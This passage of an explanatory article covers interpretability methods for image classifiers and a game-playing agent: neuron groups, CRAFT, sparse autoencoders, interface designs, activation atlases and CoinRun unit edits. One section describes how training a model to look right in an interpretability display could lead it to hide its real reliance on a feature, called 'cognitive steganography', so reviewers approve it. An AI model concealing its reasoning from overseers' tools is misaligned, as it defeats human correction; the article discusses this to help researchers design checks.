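If each layer is factorised separately, a group in an early layer may feed several groups in a later one, which makes a display of the connections hard to follow. The 2018 researchers changed the matrix before factorising it so that earlier groups would combine naturally into later ones.

Suppose the later layer has two groups, "dog head" and "cat head". The method computes how much each neuron in the earlier layer contributes to each of them. It then divides the neuron's activation in proportion to the absolute values of these attributions. Take a fur channel with an activation of 4 at two positions:

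| Position | Attribution to dog head | Attribution to cat head | Share for dog head | Share for cat head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the dog's ear | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Beside the cat's eye | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 3 |

The fur channel now fills two columns, so the factorisation can put dog fur and cat fur into separate groups even though one detector responds to both. Merging the duplicate columns afterwards gives a factorisation of the original matrix.

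The second row shows one weakness. The fur beside the cat's eye counts against "cat head", but the absolute value assigns it there as if it counted in favour. With six later groups, the matrix also becomes six times as wide. The researchers said they were not confident that this was the best way to define compatibility and expected that later work might replace it.

### Why a new photograph needs new groups

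The rows of H describe which channels responded together in one photograph. In the example, ear and fur always appeared in the ratio two to one. Suppose another photograph has a position with a fur activation of 5 and no ear or whiskers, so its row in V is (0, 5, 0). The closest match that the groups from the first photograph allow is (2, 1, 0), which leaves out most of the fur activation and includes an ear activation that isn't in the data.

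The 2018 article therefore computes new groups for every image. This keeps each display short, but the third group for one photograph has no connection with the third group for the next, so a user can't count how often "the ear group" affected a decision across a thousand photographs. The article suggests that directions that are meaningful across the whole dataset would be better for studying many examples or comparing models.

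### Concept activation vectors and CRAFT

A person can choose the meaning of such a direction in advance. In the concept activation vector method, developed by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, a person collects images of a concept such as stripes. The method learns a combination of channels that represents the concept in one layer, then measures how fast a class score changes along that direction. If the vector is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the gradient is (0.5, 0.2, −0.3), the score rises by 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52 per unit. This works well for testing a suspicion, such as that a classifier relies on stripes, but it won't reveal a concept nobody thought to collect images for.

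*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) extended NMF to find concepts without such a collection. To explain the class "parachute", CRAFT takes images that the network classified as parachutes, including those it misclassified. It cuts them into random crops, passes each crop through the network and averages each channel over positions. V now has one row per crop instead of one per position, and the rows of H become concepts shared by many images. For a new photograph, CRAFT keeps H fixed and calculates only the non-negative amounts of each concept that best reproduce the activations.

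To estimate a concept's importance, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, runs the rest of the network, and repeats this many times. A concept's importance is the average variance that remains in the output when all other concepts are held fixed, divided by the total variance. Because this includes interactions between concepts, the values can add up to more than 1. For example, if the output is the product of two of the random numbers, each of the two concepts has an importance of 4/7. In Fel and colleagues' tests, removing concepts in order of this importance lowered the class score faster than using the order from Kim's gradient-based measure.

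CRAFT can also help explain a mistake. ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two concepts CRAFT identified as most influential were dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski pants, which people often wear to clear snow.

Some concepts remain unclear because the network merges several ideas in its later layers. CRAFT splits such a concept into sub-concepts by taking the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and factorising their activations in an earlier layer. Fel and colleagues tested the sub-concepts by asking people to find the odd one out among five crops. Laypeople's accuracy rose from 61% with the original concepts to 67% with the sub-concepts. Machine-learning experts' accuracy rose from 70% to 75%, but there were only 36 experts, so the increase could have been due to chance. Guessing would give 20%, so the original concepts were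 already fairly coherent.

CRAFT inherits the weaknesses of NMF. Its answer is not guaranteed to be unique, although results varied little between runs in the researchers' experiments, and it needs enough images of the class. The researchers also admit that some concepts are hard to name, so people may see what they expect in them.

### Sparse autoencoders

CRAFT describes a class with a handful of concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to describe everything a layer represents, using more directions than the layer has channels. The extra directions are motivated by the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks store more patterns than they have channels because several patterns can share a channel. If this is right, polysemantic units are a normal result of training.

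Suppose two channels have to represent three things:

- cat = (1, 0)
- car = (0.6, 0.8)
- dog = (0, 1)

The first channel responds to cats and cars, and the second to cars and dogs. But cats, cars and dogs each correspond to a different direction in the space of the two channels, so someone who knows these directions can tell a cat from a car by looking at both channels together.

An SAE has to learn these directions from activations alone. Its encoder multiplies the activations a by a matrix of weights E, adds a bias b and applies a function σ that leaves few values above zero. Its decoder then adds up the directions in the matrix D in those amounts:

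z = σ(aE + b), â = zD

Training adjusts E, b and D to make the reconstruction â close to a. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest values in z and sets the others to zero. An older version adds λ · Σz to the error, which penalises every active direction.

With K = 1 and the three directions above as encoder weights, the activations (0.6, 0.8) produce 0.6 for cat, 1 for car and 0.8 for dog. The SAE keeps only car and reconstructs the activations exactly. The same activations could also come from a faint cat (0.6) next to a clear dog (0.8). The sparsity constraint favours the explanation with fewer parts. This is reasonable if most patterns are rare, but it is an assumption about the network, and the explanation would be wrong for a photograph that contained a faint cat and a clear dog.

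*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) points out that SAEs, NMF and older clustering methods all minimise the same reconstruction error under different constraints. SAEs can learn from huge datasets in small batches. On four large vision models, they also reconstructed activations more accurately than two variants of NMF at the same sparsity.

| Method | Fitted to | Number of directions | Coding of a new photograph |
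|---|---|---|---|
| NMF for one image | One photograph | A few, such as 6 | A new factorisation |
| Concept activation vector | Chosen examples of a concept | One per concept | A weighted sum of channels |
| CRAFT | Crops from many images | A few per class, such as 10 | A small optimisation with H fixed |
| SAE | Activations from a large dataset | Often thousands | One pass through the encoder |

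### Are learned directions easier to read than channels?

Training aligns some meanings with a network's individual channels, so the channels are not an arbitrary choice of unit. *Network Dissection* (2017) replaced the 256 channels of a layer in AlexNet, an early image classifier, with random combinations of them. The more it mixed the channels, the fewer of the combinations matched a human concept. A direction chosen for a purpose may still be clearer than a channel.

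Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested this with people. They picked 80 neurons in each of two classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that excited it most, used CRAFT to extract ten directions from its layer, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited either the neuron or the direction, beside nine contrasting images, and chose which of two new images shared the pattern. The analysis covered 392 people, each of whom saw only neurons or only directions.

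| Experiment | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, similar objects in both sets | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, similar objects in both sets | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The first experiment had a loophole: if the contrasting images all showed monkeys, for example, a participant could reject the new image with a monkey without understanding the pattern. In the other two experiments, the researchers chose contrasting images from the same or related categories, which they say closed the loophole only partly. The advantage of learned directions on ResNet50 then grew from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points.

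Directions from deeper layers were easier to recognise (correlations of 0.35 and 0.38 with depth), while the trend for neurons was weaker and not statistically significant. This fits the idea that later layers mix more meanings in each channel. The directions in ResNet50 were also spread over more channels than those in VGG16. People found the two networks' neurons about equally readable, but they found ResNet50's learned directions more readable than VGG16's. A ranking of models by the readability of their neurons may therefore depend more on how the models distribute meanings across channels than on how clear those meanings are.

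The test favours learned directions in one respect, because each direction was the most prominent of ten, while the neurons were fixed in advance. The result shows that the images that excite a neuron often contain a clearer pattern than the one the neuron represents. It doesn't show that every direction in a layer is readable, and Colin and colleagues leave dictionaries fitted to whole layers to future research. The directions were also as relevant as the neurons, since they affected the networks' decisions at least as much.

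The experiment also does not establish that SAEs are readable, because CRAFT uses NMF. Colin and colleagues chose NMF partly because an SAE can learn directions with negative weights, which may point to activations that the layer can never produce, and partly because SAE results depend heavily on the training settings.

### How stable are SAEs in vision models?

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can find different directions. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues repeated training with only the random starting values changed. They paired the directions from two runs as well as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs, so identical sets would score 1. TopK SAEs on DINOv2, a large vision model, scored about 0.5, lower than classical methods. For the class "rabbit", the second most important concept in one run had no close counterpart in another.

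An average similarity of 0.5 could mean that about half the concepts survive a second run, as the researchers interpreted it, or that every direction moved by 60 degrees and none survived intact. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) instead counted a direction as reappearing if it had any partner with a similarity above 0.5. By this generous standard, the share that reappeared ranged from 50% for CLIP to 84% for DINOv2. Directions that reappeared were not consistently easier for people to locate in an image, so an unstable direction can still be readable, but treating it as one of the network's own basic concepts is risky.

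Archetypal SAEs are more stable than ordinary SAEs because they require every direction to be a weighted average of activations from real images. This constraint also rules out directions far from any activation the layer produces. Fel and colleagues report that archetypal SAEs have stability close to that of classical methods, and that a slightly relaxed version reconstructs activations as well as ordinary SAEs. However, a stable method can still return the same misleading directions every time.

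SAE reconstructions also missed between 10% and 29% of the variance in the activations of the six models that Colin and colleagues studied, and a decision may depend on the missing part. Most of these SAEs had 7,680 directions, with up to 38 active at each of 196 positions, so a display of every active direction could need up to 7,448 values for one image. An interface still has to select the directions with the largest attributions or group them again, which NMF could do because the values are non-negative.

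### Signs that a grouping has failed

The most direct test is to replace the layer's activations with the reconstruction WH and run the rest of the network. If the Labrador logit drops from 12 to 7, the groups have lost information that contributed to the logit, even if the squared error is small. Using more groups may help, as may factorising attributions instead of activations. For CRAFT or an SAE, a poor reconstruction of one photograph suggests that the photograph contains something the learned directions don't cover.

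Repeating the factorisation from other starting values costs little. A group that appears in only one run of five should not carry an explanation.

Other failures are visible in the display. Two groups with nearly the same map and image usually mean that there are too many groups. A group that covers the dog, the cat and the carpet probably mixes several things, and separating them requires more groups or an earlier layer. A group whose strongest crops have nothing in common is still a poor group, even if its feature image looks convincing. A total attribution near zero should also be checked, because strong positive and negative effects may have cancelled out.

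## How to combine the parts into one interface

Feature images, attributions and groups become useful when a display connects them to the photograph. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* presents five main designs for such a display. Each shows some information from the start and the rest when the reader points at something.

### The semantic dictionary

The simplest design pairs each activation with a feature image. As the reader moves the pointer across the photograph of the puppy and the kitten, an outline marks one of the 196 positions in mixed4d, a square 16 pixels wide. A row of feature images appears next to the photograph, sorted by activation, with a bar under each image to show how strongly that channel responded. When the pointer is over the puppy's ear, the row might begin with a drooping ear and a patch of fur. The reader learns what the network detected there without needing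 channel numbers.

Generating images for all of GoogLeNet's channels takes a few hours on a graphics processor, but this only has to be done once. Each new photograph then needs a single forward pass. The same design also works for directions, which matters for networks whose channels are harder to interpret than GoogLeNet's.

The released code shows only the four strongest channels at each position and leaves out the other 524, which can have a larger total activation than the four shown. For example, if the four have activations of 10, 9, 8 and 7, and a hundred others have an activation of 1, the visible channels total 34 and the hidden ones 100. The outlined square is also smaller than the area that produced the activations, because every layer combines each position with its neighbours. An ear detector may therefore respond partly because of an eye outside the square.

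### Pictures or words as labels

To show what a detector responds to, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* recommends a typical example instead of a word such as "floppy ear". The example should be in the medium that the network processes, such as an image for an image classifier or a sound clip for an audio model. A word discards detail, such as the differences between GoogLeNet's several floppy-ear detectors, and some patterns have no name. A network might even learn abstractions that seem alien to people and that language could not describe at all.

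In practice, people name the pictures anyway, including the researchers. The blog post that announced *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* praises the displays for letting readers see that "the floppy ear detector fired". The appendix of *Feature Visualization* catalogues GoogLeNet's channels with captions such as "Bookshelves". If a picture has no caption, each reader names it on their own. One may think "floppy ear" and another "brown fur with a fold", and neither will notice the disagreement unless they discuss it.

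An advantage of written labels is that people can test them. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the features of language models, lists two machine-written descriptions for one feature of Google's Gemma 2 27B. One is "building blocks and units", and the other describes a detector for the exact phrase "building blocks". Testing the feature on a text about units that never uses the phrase would help to decide between them. Pictures keep detail that labels lose, but people can still give the feature the wrong name. A display can reduce that risk by showing the feature image with a provisional label and photographs that could prove the label wrong.

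### The grid of feature images

The semantic dictionary covers one position at a time. To show the whole photograph, the 2018 researchers generated an image for each position, using the 528 activations there as the direction to visualise. They arranged the 196 images in a 14 by 14 grid that resembles a mosaic of the original picture. Grids for several layers show how the representation develops, from edges in mixed3a to ears, snouts and legs in later layers. These images are specific to one photograph, so every new photograph needs another 196, whereas a semantic dictionary can reuse its channel images.

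If the search treats every position separately, neighbouring images can look inconsistent. *Activation Grids*, the notebook with the researchers' code for this display, gives the example of dog snouts that face left in some cells and right in others. Its solution is to factorise the activations into six groups with NMF and let similar positions share part of their image. The parameters of the image at position i are:

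0.7 · uᵢ + 0.5 · Σⱼ gᵢⱼ · sⱼ

Here uᵢ is specific to position i, sⱼ is a component for group j that all positions share, and gᵢⱼ is how active that group is at position i, scaled so that its highest value is 1. The search adjusts both u and s. It can still produce any image at any position, but it now finds similar images for similar positions more easily.

Sharing parameters between cells makes the grid much easier to read, but part of the grid's coherence then comes from the drawing method. A reader who sees a snout continue smoothly across three cells may conclude that the network represents one continuous snout. The activations might support that conclusion, but the smooth join does not prove it, and the finished grid doesn't show that its cells share parameters. Comparing the grid with one made without sharing would show how much the method contributed.

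A grid of equal cells also hides how strongly the network responded, because the search produces a vivid image even for a weak activation. The researchers therefore scaled each cell's area by the length of the position's activation vector:

m[x, y] = √(Σ A[x, y, z]²), summed over all channels z

If only two channels respond, with activations of 3 and 4, the activation vector has a length of 5. Activations of 6 and 8 give a length of 10 and a cell with twice the area. Cells showing plain carpet are small, while those showing the animals' faces are large. A cell's size does not measure its effect on the decision. Each cell also merges everything detected at its position into one image, so the reader cannot separate an ear from the fur around it.

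### A saliency map for a thousand classes

The next design adds attribution to the grid. For every position in each displayed layer, it computes the attribution to all 1,000 classes, or 196,000 numbers in mixed4d alone. Dimensionality reduction compresses the 1,000 values at each position into a colour, and the display lays these colours over the scaled grid. Positions with similar colours support similar classes, so the puppy and the kitten appear in different colours before the reader has chosen a class.

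When the reader points at a position, a legend lists the classes to which that position contributes most. The display also computes attribution between hidden layers, so it can darken the other layers except where they are connected to that position. For example, a reader can start from a position on the puppy's head in a late layer and see which parts of an earlier layer contributed to it. The researchers describe the colours as "information scent", a term for cues that suggest where to look more closely.

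The colours are only a cue, because they reduce an attribution with a thousand components to three. If the main difference in a photograph is between dogs and cats, the colours will mostly show that difference. Two positions on the puppy could look the same even though one favours "Labrador retriever" and the other "beagle". Readers can see this in the legend only if they point at both positions. Like any spatial attribution, the display also cannot show which detector at a position was responsible.

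### Channels and the links between them

The channel view divides the layers by detector instead. For each layer, it shows a short row of feature images, one for each of the channels that contributed most to the output. Pointing at a channel lays a heatmap of its activations over the photograph, and the legend lists the classes that the channel supports most. Clicking a channel shows the channels in earlier layers that contributed most to it and the channels in later layers that it supported most.

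A reader could click on a floppy ear in mixed4d and trace it back to curves and fur textures, then forward to a dog's head. This begins to explain how the network combined its evidence, which neither a heatmap over the photograph nor a list of detectors can do alone. But following only the strongest link at each step can oversimplify the explanation. If one earlier channel contributes 0.6 to the ear detector and thirty others contribute 0.08 each, the thirty together contribute 2.4, four times as much as the strongest one. According to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, it would take a person hours to go through all the channels that slightly affect an output.

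### The neuron-group diagram

The last design uses neuron groups to show what the network detected and where. For a single layer, it places the photograph next to a dark panel that shows each group in its own colour. Below them is a row of feature images, one per group, each on a background of its group's colour. Pointing at an image darkens the photograph except where that group is active. With six groups, the reader can scan a summary of the whole layer in a few seconds.

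The groups can also have attributions. In one of the researchers' examples, six groups in mixed4d had the following attributions to two classes. They are listed by where in the photograph each group was most active, from the puppy on the left to the kitten on the right.

| Group | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
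| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 |

The pattern is plausible. The two leftmost groups support "Labrador retriever" and count slightly against "tiger cat", while the two rightmost groups do the opposite. Group 4 supports both classes about equally, so it does little to explain a choice between them.

Ian Johnson built a Sankey diagram to cover several layers. This type of chart draws flows as bands, with wider bands for larger flows. The bands here connect groups in successive layers, showing which early groups feed into later ones. Of the five designs, this one gives the shortest account of how the network reached its decision, but it also relies on the most processing. The factorisation loses some of the activations, and the groups apply only to this photograph. Because a band's width cannot be negative, the diagram also needs something else, such as colour, to show contributions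 that count against a class.

### The design grammar

These designs are a few of the many possible ones, which *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes with a grammar. An interface consists of elements, each with a content and a style. The content can be activations or attributions, and the style can be feature images or an ordinary chart such as a heatmap. The content belongs to a layer, which the designer has broken into atoms: positions, channels, neurons or groups. Operations can then filter the content or project it onto something else. For example, the heatmap in the channel view projects the activations of one hidden-layer channel onto the pixels of the photograph.

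In these terms, the semantic dictionary is a single element that shows a hidden layer's neuron activations as feature images. The researchers draw such descriptions as a grid of layers and atoms, with points for elements and lines for the connections between them.

GoogLeNet has nine modules. With four kinds of atom, two contents and two styles, there are 9 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 144 possible elements before the designer adds any filter or link. The grammar helps a designer notice options, such as showing attribution where an earlier display showed activation. It cannot rank them, because nothing in it describes what a person will understand. The choice has to start from the reader's question:

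| Question | Atoms | Content | Filter or operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the network detect here? | Neurons at one position | Activation | Keep the strongest few |
| What did it detect across the photograph? | Positions | Activation | Scale each cell by the length of its vector |
| Which areas supported which classes? | Positions | Attribution to all classes | Reduce to colours, with a list of classes on hover |
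| Which detectors supported this class? | Channels | Attribution to the class | Keep the largest |
| Why this class and not that one? | Channels | Difference between two attributions | Keep the largest in each direction |
| Where did this detector respond? | Neurons in one channel | Activation | Project onto the photograph |
| What is the short version? | Groups | Activation | Factorise into about six groups |
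| How did early features lead to later ones? | Groups in several layers | Attribution between layers | Match the groups across layers |

### Comparing "Labrador retriever" with "tiger cat"

The opening figure of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* answers the fifth question in the table. The network is given a photograph of two animals, and the reader wants to know what supports each of two labels. The paper derives the figure from the grammar in three steps.

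The first step is to choose the channels of mixed4d as atoms. This layer is late enough to contain detectors for parts of animals, and the feature images let readers recognise what its channels detect. At this point, the display would be 528 images in no useful order.

The second step filters them by attribution to the two classes. Here is an invented example with five channels, in which net evidence is the attribution to "Labrador retriever" minus the attribution to "tiger cat":

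| Channel | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat | Net evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Floppy ear | 1.5 | −0.3 | 1.8 |
| Snout | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Stripes | −0.1 | 1.0 | −1.1 |
| Pointed ear | −0.4 | 0.8 | −1.2 |

If the figure ranked channels by each class's own attribution, fur would come first in both lists, although it hardly distinguishes the two animals. Ranking by net evidence puts the floppy ear first for the Labrador and the pointed ear first for the cat. The difference is also the right quantity for comparing two probabilities, because the softmax function gives:

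P(Labrador) / P(tiger cat) = exp(S(Labrador) − S(tiger cat))

Net evidence of 1.8 therefore multiplies this ratio by exp(1.8), or about 6, if the linear estimate behind the attribution holds. The fur's 0.2 multiplies it by only about 1.2.

The third step adds detail on demand. When the reader points at the floppy-ear feature image, a heatmap shows where in the photograph that channel responded. The explanation makes sense if the heatmap is brightest on the puppy's ear, but if it is brightest on the carpet, the channel may have misfired or its feature image may be misleading.

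The finished figure is compact because it covers only one layer and a few channels. The reader's choice of the second class determines which channels appear. With "beagle" in place of "tiger cat", the floppy-ear channel would probably rank much lower, since it supports both dogs. Net evidence also hides the values behind it. In the researchers' example with six groups, group 3 has a net evidence of −1.20 + 1.98 = 0.78 in favour of "Labrador retriever", but only because it lowers the cat's logit more than the Labrador's. Showing both logit effects alongside the net evidence prevents this misunderstanding.

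### How a correct display can mislead

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* says that an interface should not lead people to wrong conclusions about the model, including conclusions that the display never states. The researchers compare this standard with a principle that Jock Mackinlay formulated for data visualisation in 1986. They expected future methods to cover more of a model's behaviour, but thought the standard would still be necessary. They admitted that their own interfaces had room to improve.

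An interface can mislead readers even when every number in it is accurate. The channel view selects channels by attribution, but its heatmaps show activation. Suppose that, in an image of a puppy and a kitten, a fur channel has an activation of 3 on the puppy, where its gradient for "Labrador retriever" is 0.5, and an activation of 5 on the kitten, where its gradient is 0. Its attribution is 1.5, all from the puppy, and this is enough for the channel to be shown. But the heatmap is brightest on the kitten, so a reader could easily conclude that the kitten's fur counted as evidence for a Labrador. A second heatmap showing attribution would correct this impression.

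A short list of channels can also hide a feature whose influence is spread over many of them. For example, a watermark could act through twenty channels that contribute 0.1 each. Together they would add 2 to the logit, more than the floppy ear adds in the example above, but none of them may rank in the top ten. A reader who sees only those ten could wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores the watermark. The display could at least warn readers that much is missing by stating what share of the total attribution its ten channels account for.

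The standard concerns what people conclude, so a designer has to check it by asking readers what they believe after using the display and comparing their beliefs with the model's behaviour. The 2018 researchers did not do this, and peer review could not replace it. Justin Gilmer was the acting editor, and the reviewers were Qiqi Yan, Guillaume Alain and one anonymous person. Yan was well placed to judge the attribution because he was one of the three researchers who introduced integrated gradients. The article does not describe the reviewers' criticisms. Distill's worksheet for reviewers counted new interfaces and "tools for thought" as research contributions, so an article could merit publication there for its designs without proof that they helped anyone.

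### Tracing a detector back to its training examples

The researchers also proposed several interfaces that they did not build. One would treat the training photographs as another set of atoms. Koh and Liang had shown in 2017 how to estimate the influence of a training example on a model's output. In its simplest form, the influence of example i on some quantity Q is:

Q(trained on all examples) − Q(trained without example i)

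Computing this directly would mean retraining GoogLeNet for each of 1.2 million photographs, so their method estimates the difference from the trained model. In their work, Q is the model's loss on a test example, a measure of how wrong its output is. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* suggests two more choices of Q inside the network. If Q is the activation of a floppy-ear detector, the display would show which photographs led the network to respond to this ear. If Q is the detector's attribution to "Labrador retriever", it would show which photographs led the network to treat such ears as evidence for that class.

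The answers could differ, because photographs of spaniels might have helped to form the detector, while the link to "Labrador retriever" would depend more on photographs with that label. If the network gave floppy ears too much weight as evidence for a Labrador, having both answers would help someone decide which photographs to add or relabel.

### Comparing models

Another proposal is to compare several models, or one model at different stages of training. A user might want to see what changed when a classifier trained on everyday photographs was adapted to medical scans. At the time, most comparisons covered only the models' outputs, though researchers had begun to compare hidden layers too.

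Deciding which atoms to place side by side is difficult because two networks trained separately need not have the same detector in channel 100. A program could match channels that respond to the same photographs, but one network may have three floppy-ear detectors where the other has one. Matching each channel with a single partner would leave two of the three unmatched, making the second network appear to lack something it only represents differently. Directions or groups might match better than channels, but both depend on how the designer computed them.

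### Feedback on a model's reasons

The most ambitious proposal would let people change a network through the interface. Training from human feedback usually rewards good outputs. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* points out that this can miss problems that rarely show in the outputs during training, such as a subtle bias or a decision rule that would only cause harm outside the training tasks. If people could also judge the reasons that an interface displays, training might produce models that make the right decisions for the right reasons. Such training is technically possible because nearly all the methods in these interfaces are differentiable, so gradients can pass through them to the network's weights.

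For example, suppose a reviewer sees that a lawn detector contributes to the class "St Bernard" and marks this as a bad reason. Training could then minimise:

L = L_task + μ · |R_lawn|

L_task is the usual classification error, R_lawn is the lawn detector's attribution, and μ sets how much the reviewer's objection counts. Ideally, the network will learn to rely on the dog instead.

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" warns that optimising a model to look right in the interface "may lead to the model fooling us". The penalty measures only what the display shows, so training can lower it while the network still relies on the lawn. Training could move the information about the lawn into channels whose feature images look like fur. It could also make the lawn detector's effect on the logit saturate, which brings the attribution to 0 even though removing the detector would still lower the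 logit. In either case, the reviewer would see the lawn disappear from the display and approve the model.

All of this can happen without the model intending to deceive, because training favours any change in the weights that lowers L. The researchers mention "cognitive steganography" as a name for related ideas, after the practice of hiding a message inside something harmless. The network that Geirhos and colleagues deliberately altered shows that a network can be accurate and still produce misleading feature images, but not how often training with such a penalty would lead to this.

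A reviewer would therefore need checks that aren't used in training. In the example, they could remove the lawn detector and measure the logit, or test the network on images of St Bernards on snow and lawns without dogs. If the score for "St Bernard" still rises when only the grass changes, the network still relies on grass, and the interface no longer shows it.

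## What such interfaces have revealed about real models

A display can suggest why a network made a decision, but confirming that explanation takes an experiment. Editing a unit, or the weights that receive its activation, tests that explanation more directly than editing the photograph because it shows whether the network uses that unit.

Three studies published in Distill between 2019 and 2021 ran such tests on an image classifier, a game-playing agent and CLIP, a model that matches images with text. These models are now old, but researchers have since applied the same combination of units, attributions and groups to language models and newer vision networks.

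### Activation atlases

The 2018 grid of feature images covers one photograph. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) combines a million photographs into a single map of a GoogLeNet layer. The researchers took the vector of activations at one random position in each photograph and used UMAP to arrange the vectors on a plane so that similar ones lay close together. They then laid a grid over the plane, averaged the vectors in each cell and generated a feature image for each average. They also averaged the attributions in each cell and labelled the cell with the class that the average supported most.

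The activation atlas of layer mixed4c runs from animal heads through fur and legs to sand and water. Sand and water have separate images there, and both support the class "sandbar". In mixed5b, the last layer before the class scores, they merge into one image. Each image shows the average of the activations in its cell, which can mislead if the cell is too large. For example, if two photographs produce the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) in the same cell, its image shows (1, 1), a combination that neither photograph produced.

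Carter and colleagues obtained their testable findings by comparing two classes, arranging the feature images by the difference between their attributions to "grey whale" and "great white shark". One image on the shark side looked like a baseball, and its strongest attributions were to various kinds of ball. They suspected that one detector responded both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale should make the network more likely to choose "great white shark". A small baseball changed the top class to the shark, while a larger one changed it to "baseball".

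In a comparison of "snorkel" and "scuba diver", a shiny metal object on the diver's side mainly supported "steam locomotive". The network seemed to use its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. Noodles distinguished "wok" from "frying pan", but pasting them into a photograph of a frying pan had a weaker effect. This agrees with the display, where the noodles lay nearer the middle, indicating a smaller difference in attribution.

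The researchers then tried sets of ten patches on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The model reclassified about two in five photographs as the intended class, or about one in two when they chose the best corner and size for the patch. They also compared each patch with random noise to check whether it worked only by covering up evidence for the original class.

These results confirm that the network can treat a baseball as evidence for a shark. They support less strongly the idea that a single detector is responsible, because separate detectors for stitching and teeth could both support the shark class. Removing the suspected direction and measuring the network's response to baseballs and to sharks would distinguish the two explanations. Carter and colleagues tested only GoogLeNet, and not every pair of classes yielded a working patch. They expected a different method to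 be better for a systematic search, but the atlas had led them to patches they hadn't known to look for.

### A game-playing agent and its blind spots

In the video game CoinRun, the player avoids buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin at the end of a level. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to train a small convolutional network to play the game. For each frame, the network outputs both a probability for each of nine actions and a value, which estimates the chance of reaching the coin, discounted for time. They used integrated gradients to attribute this value to the third of five convolutional layers, where they found the most readable features.

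Feature visualisation failed on this network beyond the first layer, producing only clouds of colour. Stronger transformations, other objectives and retraining with more varied graphics did not help. Hilton and colleagues believe the network recognises objects by small patterns of pixels, which works in the game but makes its responses to other images unpredictable. They therefore illustrated each unit with patches from game frames.

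To group the channels, they applied NMF to attributions from a few thousand frames instead of to activations. With only a few groups, using attributions usually picked out more relevant objects. Four groups, for example, represented buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. The groups also kept their meanings across frames, unlike the 2018 groups, which were specific to one photograph. The finished interface laid the groups over the game in different colours, with separate panels for positive and negative attribution, and let users step through a whole attempt at a level.

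The agent failed about one level in 200, and the researchers could usually explain the failures they examined. In one, an enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The network has no memory, so it steered as if the buzzsaw were not there and could not avoid it when it reappeared. In another level, the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for one frame. The display attributed the rise to a yellow-brown shape in the background, which the network had apparently mistaken for a coin.

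To test the interface's features, the researchers edited the weights of the next layer so that it no longer received one of the directions. If a holds the activations at one position and v is the direction, the next layer in effect receives:

a′ = a − (v · a / ‖v‖²) · v

For v = (2, 1, 0) and a = (4, 2, 3), the result is (0, 0, 3). Each of the real directions consisted almost entirely of one channel, so the edit was nearly the same as switching off that channel. The researchers ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it collided with when it failed.

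| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw direction made collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as frequent and hardly changed how often the agent failed for other reasons. This is strong evidence that the agent used the direction shown in the display to avoid buzzsaws. The second edit was slightly less precise, since it also increased collisions with right-moving enemies, perhaps because enemies can change direction.

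The last row of the table shows how much of the network's buzzsaw detection the display did not capture. Removing the direction raised the agent's failures at buzzsaws by only 39% as much as complete blindness to them would have. If that direction had been the network's only way of detecting buzzsaws, the two increases should have been equal. Further edits could not make the agent more than about half blind to buzzsaws without harming its other abilities, so Hilton and colleagues concluded that the network had other ways of detecting them.

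The edits confirmed what two of the directions do, but they did not confirm the explanations of particular failures. To test the explanation of the mid-air collision, one could restore the hidden buzzsaw to the frame and see whether the agent steered differently.

Attribution also gave an incomplete picture of the agent's goal. Coins usually had a positive attribution, but in training they always appeared at the end of the level. Other researchers later found that CoinRun agents head for the end of the level rather than the coin. Hilton and colleagues had already described how such correlations can distort attributions. If the value should rise by 2% at the end of a level, the network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for a long wall that also appears there, or it could add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both methods would give much the same result on ordinary levels.

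### More varied levels, more readable features

Hilton and colleagues suspected that the features were readable because CoinRun generates its levels at random. They trained agents on different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then rated the eight features in each agent's interface by whether they responded to consistent objects and had sensible attributions. The table shows the average result for each pair of agents, and the readability scores are also averaged over the two raters.

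| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

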